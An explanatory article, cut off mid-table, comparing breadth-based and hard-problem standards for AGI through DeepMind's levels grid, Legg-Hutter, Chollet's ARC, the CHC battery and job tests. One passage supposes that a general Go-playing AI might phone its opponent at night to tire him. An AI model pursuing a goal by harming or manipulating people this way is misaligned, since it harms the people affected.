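# Should general intelligence be judged by breadth of learnable skills or by superhuman performance on hard problems?

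## What are the two ways of judging general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do many kinds of task. People disagree about how many kinds it must do and how well, but most use one of two standards. Some judge a system by the range of skills it has or can learn (the breadth standard), and others by whether it solves problems that have defeated the best human experts (the hard-problem standard).

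The two standards can lead to opposite judgments of the same systems. One imaginary system settles a famous conjecture that generations of mathematicians failed to prove, but it can't learn an office job that involves filing, keeping a calendar and handling a client's changing orders. Another can learn a hundred ordinary jobs and do each about as well as a typical worker, but it discovers nothing. People who judge by breadth would call the second system generally intelligent, while those who judge by hard problems would choose the first, even if they agree on every fact about both.

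In real arguments the conjecture is usually the Riemann hypothesis. Prime numbers (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on) get rarer as you count up, and a smooth formula predicts roughly how many there are below any given number. The hypothesis is that the formula's error never grows much beyond the square root of that number. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, in an equivalent form about where the zeta function equals zero. It stayed open until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

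The other stock example is a cure for cancer. Both were natural choices because nobody had the answer to either, so a system could not succeed by repeating a textbook. The Riemann hypothesis is also convenient because a proof is either right or wrong. The cancer example has a more emotional appeal. In *Why there is no AGI*, the commentator natlikethat argues that the promise of a cure survives scrutiny because most people want it badly and know too little about biology or drug trials to challenge it.

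### Breadth and level

Narrow AI works in one domain, however well; a chess engine is the standard example. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest. The two differ in both breadth and level, so placing AGI between them on a single scale combines two different quantities. Breadth, also called generality, is the range of different tasks a system can do or learn to do. Level is how well it does a given task, usually compared with people.

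In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026), George Musser gives two examples of how widely a system's breadth and level of skill can differ. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, because it does long division better than anyone alive and can do nothing else. The first large language models, the systems trained on text that underlie chatbots, were general but weak, and did much of the translation, poetry and legal advice they attempted badly.

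An ordinary adult also has a broad range of skills, but at a middling level. Most people can cook a meal, follow a film, calm a child and fill in a form, but aren't world-class at any of these. A superintelligence would be at the top in both breadth and performance.

People conflate breadth of learning with level of ability partly because humans are the only known species that learns so many unrelated things, so "general" and "about as capable as a human" have always described the same species. *general intelligence*, an article on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, gives a reason to expect the two to differ in machines. Evolution also gave humans special talents for walking, throwing stones and outwitting each other. A mind without those talents might be weaker than a human overall and still be able to learn a very wide variety of things. The article therefore advises against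 using AGI as another word for human-level AI.

In these terms, the hard-problem standard sets a required level of performance. A system that proves a theorem no mathematician could prove has exceeded every human at one task. Whether a system could reach that level without considerable breadth is a separate empirical question.

### The Levels of AGI table

The best-known attempt to combine breadth and performance comes from Google DeepMind. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine existing definitions and criticizes some of them for leaving out how well the system performs. It proposes a grid with performance levels as rows and breadth as columns, using example systems that date from 2023.

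| Level | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Calculator software, compilers | Crowdsourced human work, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging: equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None yet |
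| 3. Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman: better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | None yet; a system here would be a superintelligence |

("Exceptional" was originally "Virtuoso", and older discussions still use that name.)

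The grid's percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate people, not the whole population. A system's rating in the general column is the minimum level it reaches on most tasks, though it may do much better on some. Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of September 2023 Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so they rated the chatbots Emerging AGI.

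The second rule strongly affects how the two imaginary systems are rated. If the conjecture-solver can do only mathematics, it goes in the bottom left cell with Stockfish. If it can also attempt most other cognitive tasks at the level of an unskilled person, it is an Emerging AGI, and its exceptional mathematical ability does not raise its rating. The job-learner rates near Competent AGI, the level that Morris and colleagues consider the best match for many earlier ideas of AGI. A system can reach that level, or Expert, without making a great discovery.

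Musser calls the pocket calculator superhuman. Morris and colleagues don't dispute its arithmetic, but they place it at Level 0 in the grid because they don't count it as AI.

The grid is hard to apply. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* notes that it doesn't specify which tasks to test, how many of them separate a narrow system from a general one, or how to establish the human skill levels for comparison. Morris told the magazine that choosing the tasks was still "an active area of research". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which scores rival definitions of AGI against a set of criteria, gives the grid high marks for making generality an explicit axis but only partial credit for the percentiles, which need further specification before anyone can use them to judge a particular system.

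The level axis has six steps, but the two columns for breadth allow only a yes or a no. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats breadth as a matter of degree, using a scale of five steps plus a zero for systems that can do no task in any domain.

- **G.1:** The system masters one task, such as a single game, and cannot carry the ability over even to closely related ones. Their example is AlphaGo.
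- **G.2:** It masters a family of related tasks. A Waymo self-driving car handles the whole bundle that driving involves.
- **G.3:** It works across several domains that call on different cognitive abilities, for example language, logic and creative work. ChatGPT-3.5 belongs here.
- **G.4:** It works across the majority of human cognitive domains.
- **G.5:** It can do the entire range of human cognitive tasks.

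This is an improvement, since a self-driving car and a Go program differ in breadth, but the steps are far from even. G.3 ranges from a handful of unlike domains to half of everything people do with their minds. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools on the same step as ChatGPT-3.5, although they rate it higher on the three other properties they assess (autonomy, effect on the world and complexity of goals). The definitions also depend on level of performance, through words like "mastery" and "successfully", because counting the tasks a system can do requires deciding how well it must do them.

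### Having a skill and being able to learn it

AlphaGo belongs on the bottom step if one rates the finished program, which plays only Go. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the algorithms behind it were more versatile, since a variant broke previous records in chess and also excelled at Atari video games. The companion recommends judging generality more by how much a system learns than by how much it knows.

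In *Artificial Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2016) calls a system domain-specific if it cannot move to another domain without being redesigned. He points out that an average person can work as a cook, a driver or a babysitter with some teaching for each job, perhaps no more than a chance to watch someone else do it. By contrast, no number of demonstrations would teach Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, to sort mail.

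A learnable skill is one that a system lacks now but can acquire from instruction, examples or practice without being redesigned. A babysitter who has never cooked can learn to cook, but the chess computer Deep Blue would have to be redesigned to sort mail.

The companion illustrates what learning adds to existing skills with two people who have just moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to the hardware store, the grocer and the office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on the routes she knows, and a test of those routes would favour her, but she would be stuck if she had to go somewhere new. Steven Byrnes makes the same distinction, according to a commenter under the LessWrong post *if your agi definition excludes most humans it sucks*. In his view, AGI is about not knowing how to do something and then working it out, as opposed to already knowing how to do a lot of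 things.

The Alignment Forum's article illustrates how generality helps even a system with a single goal. AlphaGo's goal is to win at Go, and its plans consist entirely of legal moves. It could not have phoned its opponent Lee Sedol in the middle of the night to tire him before the next day's game, because it had no model of phones or sleep and no way to learn one. A general system with the same goal might learn that its opponent is human, that humans play worse when tired, and that phone calls wake them up.

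The breadth standard contains two possible tests, one that counts the skills a system has and one that measures what it can learn. Morris and colleagues favor the second, treating the ability to learn new tasks as a prerequisite for generality. Counting skills is easier, and formal measures of the capacity to learn have their own difficulties. The phrase "without a redesign" is also clearer for people than for software. A language model can follow instructions it receives during a task, or its developers can train it further on new examples. It is arguable whether further training counts as the system learning or as engineers building a slightly different system.

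General intelligence can also be judged by how quickly a system learns and how much data it needs. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher whom Musser interviewed, argues that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet first. He expects such a system to have read far less than people have and to learn much better than they do, which is a stricter requirement than the babysitter has to meet.

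### Where the term came from

The first known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), where he warned that it and molecular manufacturing could set off a new arms race. He defined it as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and are usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. The first criterion is about matching or beating people, and the other two are about breadth.

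Hardly anyone noticed the first use of the phrase, and a second group arrived at it independently a few years later. Ben Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* recounts that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI and could not find a title. Goertzel emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Legg later co-wrote Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues' *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which dates the coinage to 2001. The working title had been "Real AI", but Goertzel dropped it because narrow AI is also real AI, as he explained in MIRI's interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). "Strong AI" was another option, but it implied that all other AI was weak, which seemed wrong for Deep Blue, and philosophers already used the term for a claim about whether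 machines have minds.

The term "artificial general intelligence" was meant to draw a contrast with systems like Deep Blue, which played only chess. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the term caught on among researchers who thought their field had become too absorbed in single tasks such as games. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as a put-down of everybody else's work.

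The book came out in 2007. Its definition, which Burnell and colleagues quote, requires systems to handle many kinds of complex problem in different settings, and to learn how to deal with new kinds that they knew nothing about when their developers built them. It does not require them to outperform anyone. Goertzel later published a formal definition of "generality of intelligence" that separates it from "degree of intelligence". The people who spread the term therefore distinguished breadth from level early on.

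Musser's article describes how the two standards merged again. The AGI pioneers saw nothing special about the human level and always expected machines to pass it eventually, but they thought of that as AGI turning into ASI. Then business leaders took up the term "AGI". By September 2026, when OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived or be imminent with its model Astra, Musser found that the ideas of generality and superhuman intelligence seemed to have merged. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told him that many people now use "AGI" to mean ASI or something about consciousness.

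Musser does not date the change, and his article supports it mostly with testimony from people who have long been in the field, but examples are easy to find. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a text on the US Marine Corps University website, treats superintelligence and AGI as synonyms for an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant domains. The two ideas were also linked earlier than Musser's account suggests. In 1997, Gubrud argued that a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass human capability, because it would never tire, would have direct access to fast computers and databases, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling. If that is right, a machine with human breadth would also produce superhuman output, so it is understandable that people stopped distinguishing the two terms.

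In the same article, Agüera y Arcas and Goertzel disagree about whether AGI is already here. Agüera y Arcas thinks it arrived with the first language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Goertzel, who originally settled on the word "general", has been using Astra and finds that it only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

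## How can the breadth of what a system can learn be measured?

A good measure of breadth would settle part of the disagreement between Agüera y Arcas and Goertzel, but researchers have not agreed on one. Their proposals include mathematical definitions, sets of tests borrowed from psychology, and simple challenges such as learning a new job. Most of these do not reliably distinguish a system that can learn a new skill from one that already has it.

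### Reward across every possible environment

The most ambitious definition comes from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), co-written by Shane Legg, who had earlier suggested the name AGI. *Universal Intelligence* starts from the informal idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expresses it mathematically using a loop. An agent, which could be a program or a person pressing buttons, chooses an action. The environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the loop repeats.

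One example is a game with two 50-cent coins. An agent guesses how many heads will come up and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one head every time, but if the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess. Nobody explains the goal to the agent, so it has to learn what to do from the rewards.

An agent's score is a weighted sum of how well it does in every environment:

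Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over all environments μ in the set E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- μ is one environment, such as the coin game. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A random string of the same length generally has no short description.
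- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Some environments must count more than others, because there are infinitely many and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

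Because of these weights, one hard success adds little to the score. V can't exceed 1, so an environment can't add more than its weight. Completely mastering an environment with a 10-bit description adds at most 1/1,024, and mastering one with a 100-bit description adds less than 1/10³⁰. Deep Blue earns a high reward in chess, which has a small weight, and very little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after each observation, takes the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. The crude learner would play terrible chess, but it earns some reward in almost any environment with a simple pattern.

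An environment's complexity is different from its difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe an elaborate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so it is complex but trivially easy. An environment that rewards a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis is hard but simple, because it needs little more than a proof checker and a statement of the problem. Its weight in the sum would depend on the length of those programs, not on the 167 years that mathematicians have spent without finding a proof.

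Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter call this the main drawback of their definition. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build a practical test from the definition. They described the measure as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a computer can get closer and closer to the value without ever finishing.

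The choice of reference machine, which determines the language the programs are written in, causes a deeper problem. A program that is short in one language may be long in another. This hardly matters for the complexity of a long string, because changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the string. But an environment's weight halves with each extra bit, so 100 extra bits divide it by about 10³⁰.

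*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that scores on Hutter's own measure are "entirely subjective" because they depend on the choice of reference machine. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, Leike and Hutter choose a machine that gives a large weight to one peculiar environment. That environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. On that machine, doing nothing can score as close to the maximum as they like. With another choice of machine, they push the score of AIXI, the theoretically perfect agent, almost to zero.

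Leike and Hutter consider such machines unnatural, but nobody has a principled way to identify a natural one. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) argues that even with a sensible machine, environments with a complexity of 100 or less determine almost the whole score, although nearly all environments are more complex. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. The formula explains precisely why a specialist isn't general, but nobody can use it to measure how general a particular chatbot is.

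### Efficiency at acquiring skills

A lookup table can do well on Legg and Hutter's measure without learning anything. Leike and Hutter point out that a program could store what the perfect agent would do for a large number of steps and collect nearly the same reward. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet built a definition of intelligence around this problem.

Chollet argues that developers can give a program skill by writing their own knowledge into it, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by training it on practically unlimited data. To illustrate the effect of data, Chollet imagines a table of situations from a video game, each paired with a suitable action. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and copies its action. With enough entries the program could master the game, but it would still be almost helpless in any situation unlike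 those in the table. Adding entries improves its play without making it any better at generalizing.

In people, skill is usually good evidence of general intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can usually learn many other things. A chess program's skill, however, may come entirely from the general intelligence of its engineers. Chollet compares the finished program to a written proof, which is a product of the mathematician's intelligence but is not itself intelligent. This view rejects superhuman performance on hard problems as a standard, because skill at a task, however hard, demonstrates intelligence only if the task is itself to acquire a broad range of skills.

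Chollet's definition therefore scores how efficiently a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen scope of tasks. Chollet defines the last three terms with the same idea of shortest programs that Legg and Hutter use.

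- Priors are the share of the task's solution that the system already contains before training.
- Experience is the relevant information that the system receives in training, as long as it is new to the system. If a fast learner masters a task after ten examples, another ninety don't count against it.
- Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing when one already has the initial system and the simplest program that performs perfectly in training. It is zero if behavior that worked in training is good enough for the final test.

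A small example shows why good performance in training may not be enough. A program sees two labeled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The simplest rule that fits them is "positive numbers are true," but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets −0.1 right.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task whose generalization difficulty is 0.4 for both. One used priors and experience totaling 0.5, while the other used 2. Dividing 0.4 by these totals gives 0.8 and 0.2, so the system that needed less counts as four times as intelligent on this task. If a system starts with the full solution built in, its priors are 1 and its generalization difficulty is 0, so the task contributes zero even if the system performs it perfectly.

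Nobody can compute this formula exactly either, because it also relies on the lengths of shortest programs. Chollet's practical substitute was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles. Each puzzle gives about three examples of one colored grid turning into another. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with three attempts to get the answer exactly right. The puzzles require only basic knowledge that Chollet thinks people share, such as that objects persist, how to count small numbers and what symmetry is. Chollet kept 200 puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them. ARC is meant to hold priors and experience constant, which is easier than measuring them. Chollet called the hope that success on ARC would indicate broad human-like ability "highly speculative". The test has since had successors such as ARC-AGI-3.

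The definition works best for systems with similar prior knowledge. Chollet admits that quantifying this knowledge fully would be impractical, and recommends comparing only such systems. This makes it hard to compare a person with a language model trained on a large part of the internet, because nobody can say how much of a given solution the model already contained.

Efficiency also differs from breadth. If value and skill are 1 throughout, a quick learner that masters half the tasks at a ratio of 0.8 averages 0.4, while a slow learner that masters all of them at 0.2 averages 0.2, despite being twice as broad. Chollet avoids such cases by comparing only systems that can learn the same tasks, so anyone using the formula must first establish how broad the systems are. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions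 whether it is all we intuitively mean by the word.

### Separating generality from capability

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) gives each system separate scores for capability and generality. Capability measures how much a system can do, while generality measures how consistently it handles all the tasks up to the limit of its ability. A system that solves everything up to a certain difficulty and nothing beyond it is fully general by this measure, wherever that limit lies.

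To calculate the numbers, they sort the tasks by difficulty, h, and plot the system's success rate at each difficulty, ψ(h). The rest follows from the shape of that curve:

- Capability is the area under the curve, Ψ = ∫ψ(h)dh.
- M = ∫hψ(h)dh is the same sum with each success weighted by its difficulty.
- Spread is √(2M − Ψ²).
- Generality is 1 divided by spread.

When a system solves every task up to a certain difficulty and none above it, 2M equals Ψ² and the spread is zero. If it fails some easy tasks but makes up for them by solving harder ones, Ψ stays the same while M grows, so the spread increases.

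System A solves every task up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder, so its capability is 5. Its M is 5²/2 = 12.5, and its spread is √(2 × 12.5 − 5²) = 0. System B solves half of the tasks at every difficulty up to 10. Its capability is also 5 (0.5 × 10), but its M is 0.5 × 10²/2 = 25, so its spread is √(2 × 25 − 5²) = 5. System C solves only the tasks between difficulty 5 and 10, like a machine that can settle conjectures but can't file papers.

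| System | What it solves | Capability | M | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Every task up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| B | Half of the tasks at each difficulty up to 10 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| C | Every task from difficulty 5 to 10, none below | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

On a test with equally many tasks at each difficulty from 0 to 10, all three systems would score 50%, but the generality metric ranks A first and C last. The metric also doesn't require dividing the tasks into subjects beforehand, which is useful because a specialist's gaps may not match anyone's list of subjects.

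Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tried the metric on people, animals and programs. In one test, 48 people and 12 programs completed series of letters. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet had high capability but less generality than most of the people. They solved some difficult series built from such steps but failed simple series of other kinds. In another test, 496 people solved mazes, and their capability was almost uncorrelated with their generality (0.03, with generality adjusted for the range of difficulties). About 13% of them did worse on easy mazes than on hard ones. High capability therefore doesn't guarantee generality even within one type of puzzle, though results from mazes are weak evidence about breadth across ordinary life.

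The metric is only as good as its scale of difficulty. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs for classifying iris flowers, the most general was a kind of decision tree on one scale and a support vector machine, a quite different method, on another. The choice of scale would matter even more for language models, which do poorly on some tasks that people find easy. People and models could each look like system C on a scale based on what is difficult for the other.

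Generality also means little without capability, since a program that does all of the simplest tasks and nothing else has a spread of zero. The formulas could in principle apply to learning, but the experiments tested only skills that the subjects already had.

### Ten human abilities

The best-known source of scores for recent AI systems is a battery of tests modeled on human psychology, presented in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025). The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of it.

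The framework adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of data on human test-takers. Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities from it and give each one 10% of the total score, with 100% meaning AGI. They scored two of OpenAI's models as follows.

| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
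| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

On the framework's website, Hendrycks and colleagues give scores for the same two models. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so 57% is a 2025 figure, not an estimate of what current systems can do.

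GPT-5 earned all ten of the framework's mathematics points with arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, so a model that also proved the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher. The framework sets this limit because it compares systems with an educated adult, and Hendrycks and colleagues say explicitly that they aren't measuring the combined expertise of all educated people.

The total can hide large gaps between abilities. A system that scores 100% on five abilities and 0% on the other five averages 50%, and so does one that scores 50% on all ten. Using the lowest score instead of the average would distinguish them, at 0% and 50%, but would ignore any improvement outside the weakest ability. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% but no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile along with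 the total.

Hendrycks and colleagues' treatment of memory is more controversial. Developers often make up for a model's lack of lasting memory by giving it a very large context window (the text it can take into account at once) or by letting it search documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of generality. Long contexts are expensive to run and, in their view, fail on tasks that build up days or weeks of material. The memory tests therefore exclude external tools, and GPT-5 scored zero on them.

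That makes for a bad definition of AGI if the aim is to find out what a system can do. A person who forgets names but keeps an excellent address book can still run an office, and a machine that reliably looks up last week's conversation might do the same. The ban is also hard to apply consistently. A model that writes out intermediate steps before answering uses its strength in writing to make up for weaker reasoning. That looks like a contortion too, yet the GPT-5 scores come from a mode that could use such steps. Cost and inefficiency don't clearly identify contortions, since training a language model is itself extremely expensive. A future AI might consist of several parts that are incapable alone but highly capable together. It would fail the tests with some parts switched off, even if the complete system could do everything a person can.

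The ban on tools is easier to defend as a way to diagnose weaknesses. If a system fails at a month-long project, its developers will want to know whether the cause was its memory or its reasoning, and a test that allowed every tool could hide this.

In Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026, Burnell and colleagues take the opposite approach and would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the parts and people never use the model on its own. They concede that this makes a model's intelligence depend on its harness, the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. If the system can search the web, a test of how well it remembers history becomes a test of how well it searches. As a partial remedy, they would give the human comparison group the same tools.

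Burnell and colleagues also list ten faculties, but they compare a system on each one with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The result would be a profile of percentages, showing, for example, that a system beats 99% of the sample at reasoning and 20% at social understanding. So far they have published only hypothetical profiles. One obstacle is a shortage of good tests for several faculties, including attention, social cognition and learning itself, which matters most if breadth means what a system can learn.

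### Jobs, coffee and college

Other proposals test machines on what people do rather than on mental faculties. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer at Stanford, proposed an employment test, in which AI programs perform jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. The fraction of jobs they can do acceptably would measure progress towards the human level. This fraction has a practical meaning, but a thousand narrow programs could raise it as much as one general program. Nilsson therefore urged researchers to build educable systems, which could learn any of these jobs as a new employee does.

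Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple, suggested a household test. A robot enters an unfamiliar American home and makes a cup of coffee, which means finding the machine, coffee, water and a mug, and working out which buttons to press. The coffee test is hard to pass by memorizing facts because every kitchen is different. But it requires a body, so a system without one would fail even if it could learn every kind of office work, while a robot built specially for kitchens might pass.

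Goertzel's student test requires a machine to enroll at a university, take the same classes as people and earn a degree. This tests a wider range of skills than making a cup of coffee, and the courses are meant to teach students things they don't know. However, good exam results would be weak evidence of learning for a language model that may already have been trained on the textbooks, because, as Chollet argues, a system's skill can come from extensive training data rather than an ability to learn new things.

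In a New Year letter, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Andrew Ng (2026) proposes a test that includes training. A judge designs a work experience lasting several days for a test subject, either a computer or a skilled professional. The subject gets a machine with internet access, a browser and Zoom. The experience might begin with training as a call center operator and continue with real calls and regular feedback. A computer passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

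The judge doesn't reveal the job in advance. Ng complains that developers know the questions on ordinary benchmarks, or at least the type of question, and end up tuning their models to them. A fixed set of questions also covers only a small part of intelligence. Ng hopes that a demanding public test would reduce the hype about AGI too, and says it would be good if every AI system failed the first competition.

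Keeping the job secret solves only part of the problem of prior knowledge, because a model may have seen thousands of customer service conversations before it is assigned to a call center. The judge could choose a more unusual job, or invent a company with its own products and rules, and then compare performance before and after training. A system that passes as a call center operator may still fail as a bookkeeper, so a serious version of the test would need many judges and many jobs, with several days for each job.

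### Who chooses the tasks?

Ng's judge has to decide which jobs to include, and every measure so far has required a similar choice. Legg and Hutter tried to include every environment, but their scores depend on the choice of reference machine. A measure has to give some problems more weight than others, because under the no-free-lunch theorem any two optimization algorithms perform equally well on average when every possible problem counts equally.

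In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues formally that calling a system AGI has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score performance, and how much time, computing power and outside help the system may use. Majumdar also argues that a very small change in the mix of tasks can change whether a system counts as AGI.

For example, suppose AGI requires an average of 90%, and a system scores 100% on office work and 0% on household repairs. The system passes if repairs make up 10% of the test but fails if they make up 11%. A system whose average was well above 90% would still pass after such a small change, so Majumdar's point matters most for systems close to the threshold.

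Published scores depend on the weights too. Hendrycks and colleagues weight their ten abilities equally, which they describe as one of many possible choices. If mathematics counted double, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 61%, and if storing long-term memories counted double, it would fall to 52%. They also chose which abilities to include. Their list has speed, which Burnell and colleagues leave out of their own ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware. Burnell and colleagues include metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, which Hendrycks and colleagues don't list as a separate ability.

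Chollet's solution is to choose tasks that matter to people and accept that the result measures human-like intelligence. He argues that the value of one range of tasks over another is subjective, and that human tasks are the only ones people can meaningfully assess at present. This choice is reasonable because people mostly use the word "intelligence" to compare machines with themselves. However, abilities that no human has may not count, and Burnell and colleagues note that AI systems already have some, such as perceiving their surroundings by laser.

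Even among human tasks, a hospital and a software company would reasonably weight tasks differently. If evaluators publish the results for each task as well as the total, both can calculate a score using their own weights.

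## How able must a general intelligence be, and are people general?

Even if a hospital and a software company agreed on which tasks to test and how much each should count, they would still have to decide whose performance to compare the machine with. A common definition of AGI is a system that can do anything a human can do. This standard is more demanding than it sounds, because it includes composing great symphonies and working out general relativity, which hardly anyone can do.

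### Average people and geniuses

The 2025 LessWrong post *if your agi definition excludes most humans it sucks* criticizes defining AGI as a machine that can do anything a human can do. Einstein was a human, so such a machine must match Einstein. The post argues that most people who use the definition don't notice this. They present AGI as a human-level milestone, then call it distant because current models fall short of a level that almost no human reaches. People are the standard examples of general intelligence, so the post concludes that a definition that excludes nearly all of them is wrong.

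The author proposes three lower levels. "Baby AGI" solves new problems at a level well within the human range, even if below average. "Weak AGI" reasons as well as an average person but may lack, for example, long-term memory or the ability to keep learning. "Strong AGI" can do everything an average person can do on a computer. In 2025 the author thought that baby AGI clearly existed and weak AGI was almost here. The author would use the existing word "superintelligence" for a machine that matches the smartest people at everything.

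One commenter replied that a definition is bad if it *includes* most humans, because the interesting things humanity does are done by people with abilities that most others lack. The commenter added that years of warnings had taught readers to associate "AGI" with something dangerous, and that those warnings were not about current AI. The author answered that the best-known warnings, such as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, are explicitly about superintelligence.

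The commenter has a point that a stronger machine would matter more, since a machine with the abilities of an average adult would probably not discover a new law of physics. But this doesn't show that average adults lack general intelligence. Requiring a solution to a hard problem would set an even higher bar. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis before November 2026, so a definition that required such a proof would have excluded every human until then, including Einstein. Supporters of the hard-problem standard can avoid this by treating a great discovery as enough to show general intelligence, but not as necessary for it.

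"Average" also needs defining. Another commenter noted that most people don't know the rules of chess, yet we would expect an AGI to play at a rating of about 1,000, roughly that of a casual player. They suggested comparing machines with the median person after a month of training. The author accepted a similar version, with whatever training the task requires, since no system could start out knowing an organization's classified procedures. Comparing ability after training is better if breadth means learnable skill, but a month is arbitrary and too short for someone to become an accountant.

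### Legg's three levels

In Google DeepMind's December 2025 podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, Legg assigns the abilities of average people and geniuses to separate levels of AGI. Minimal AGI can do at least the kinds of cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Full AGI can do everything that human cognition has achieved, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. Superintelligence is as general as AGI but goes far beyond what humans can reach. Legg says he has tried several times to define superintelligence precisely, but every attempt had serious problems.

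His names and those of the LessWrong post overlap in a confusing way.

| What the machine can do | LessWrong post | Legg |
|---|---|---|
| Solve new problems, perhaps less well than the average person | Baby AGI | No name |
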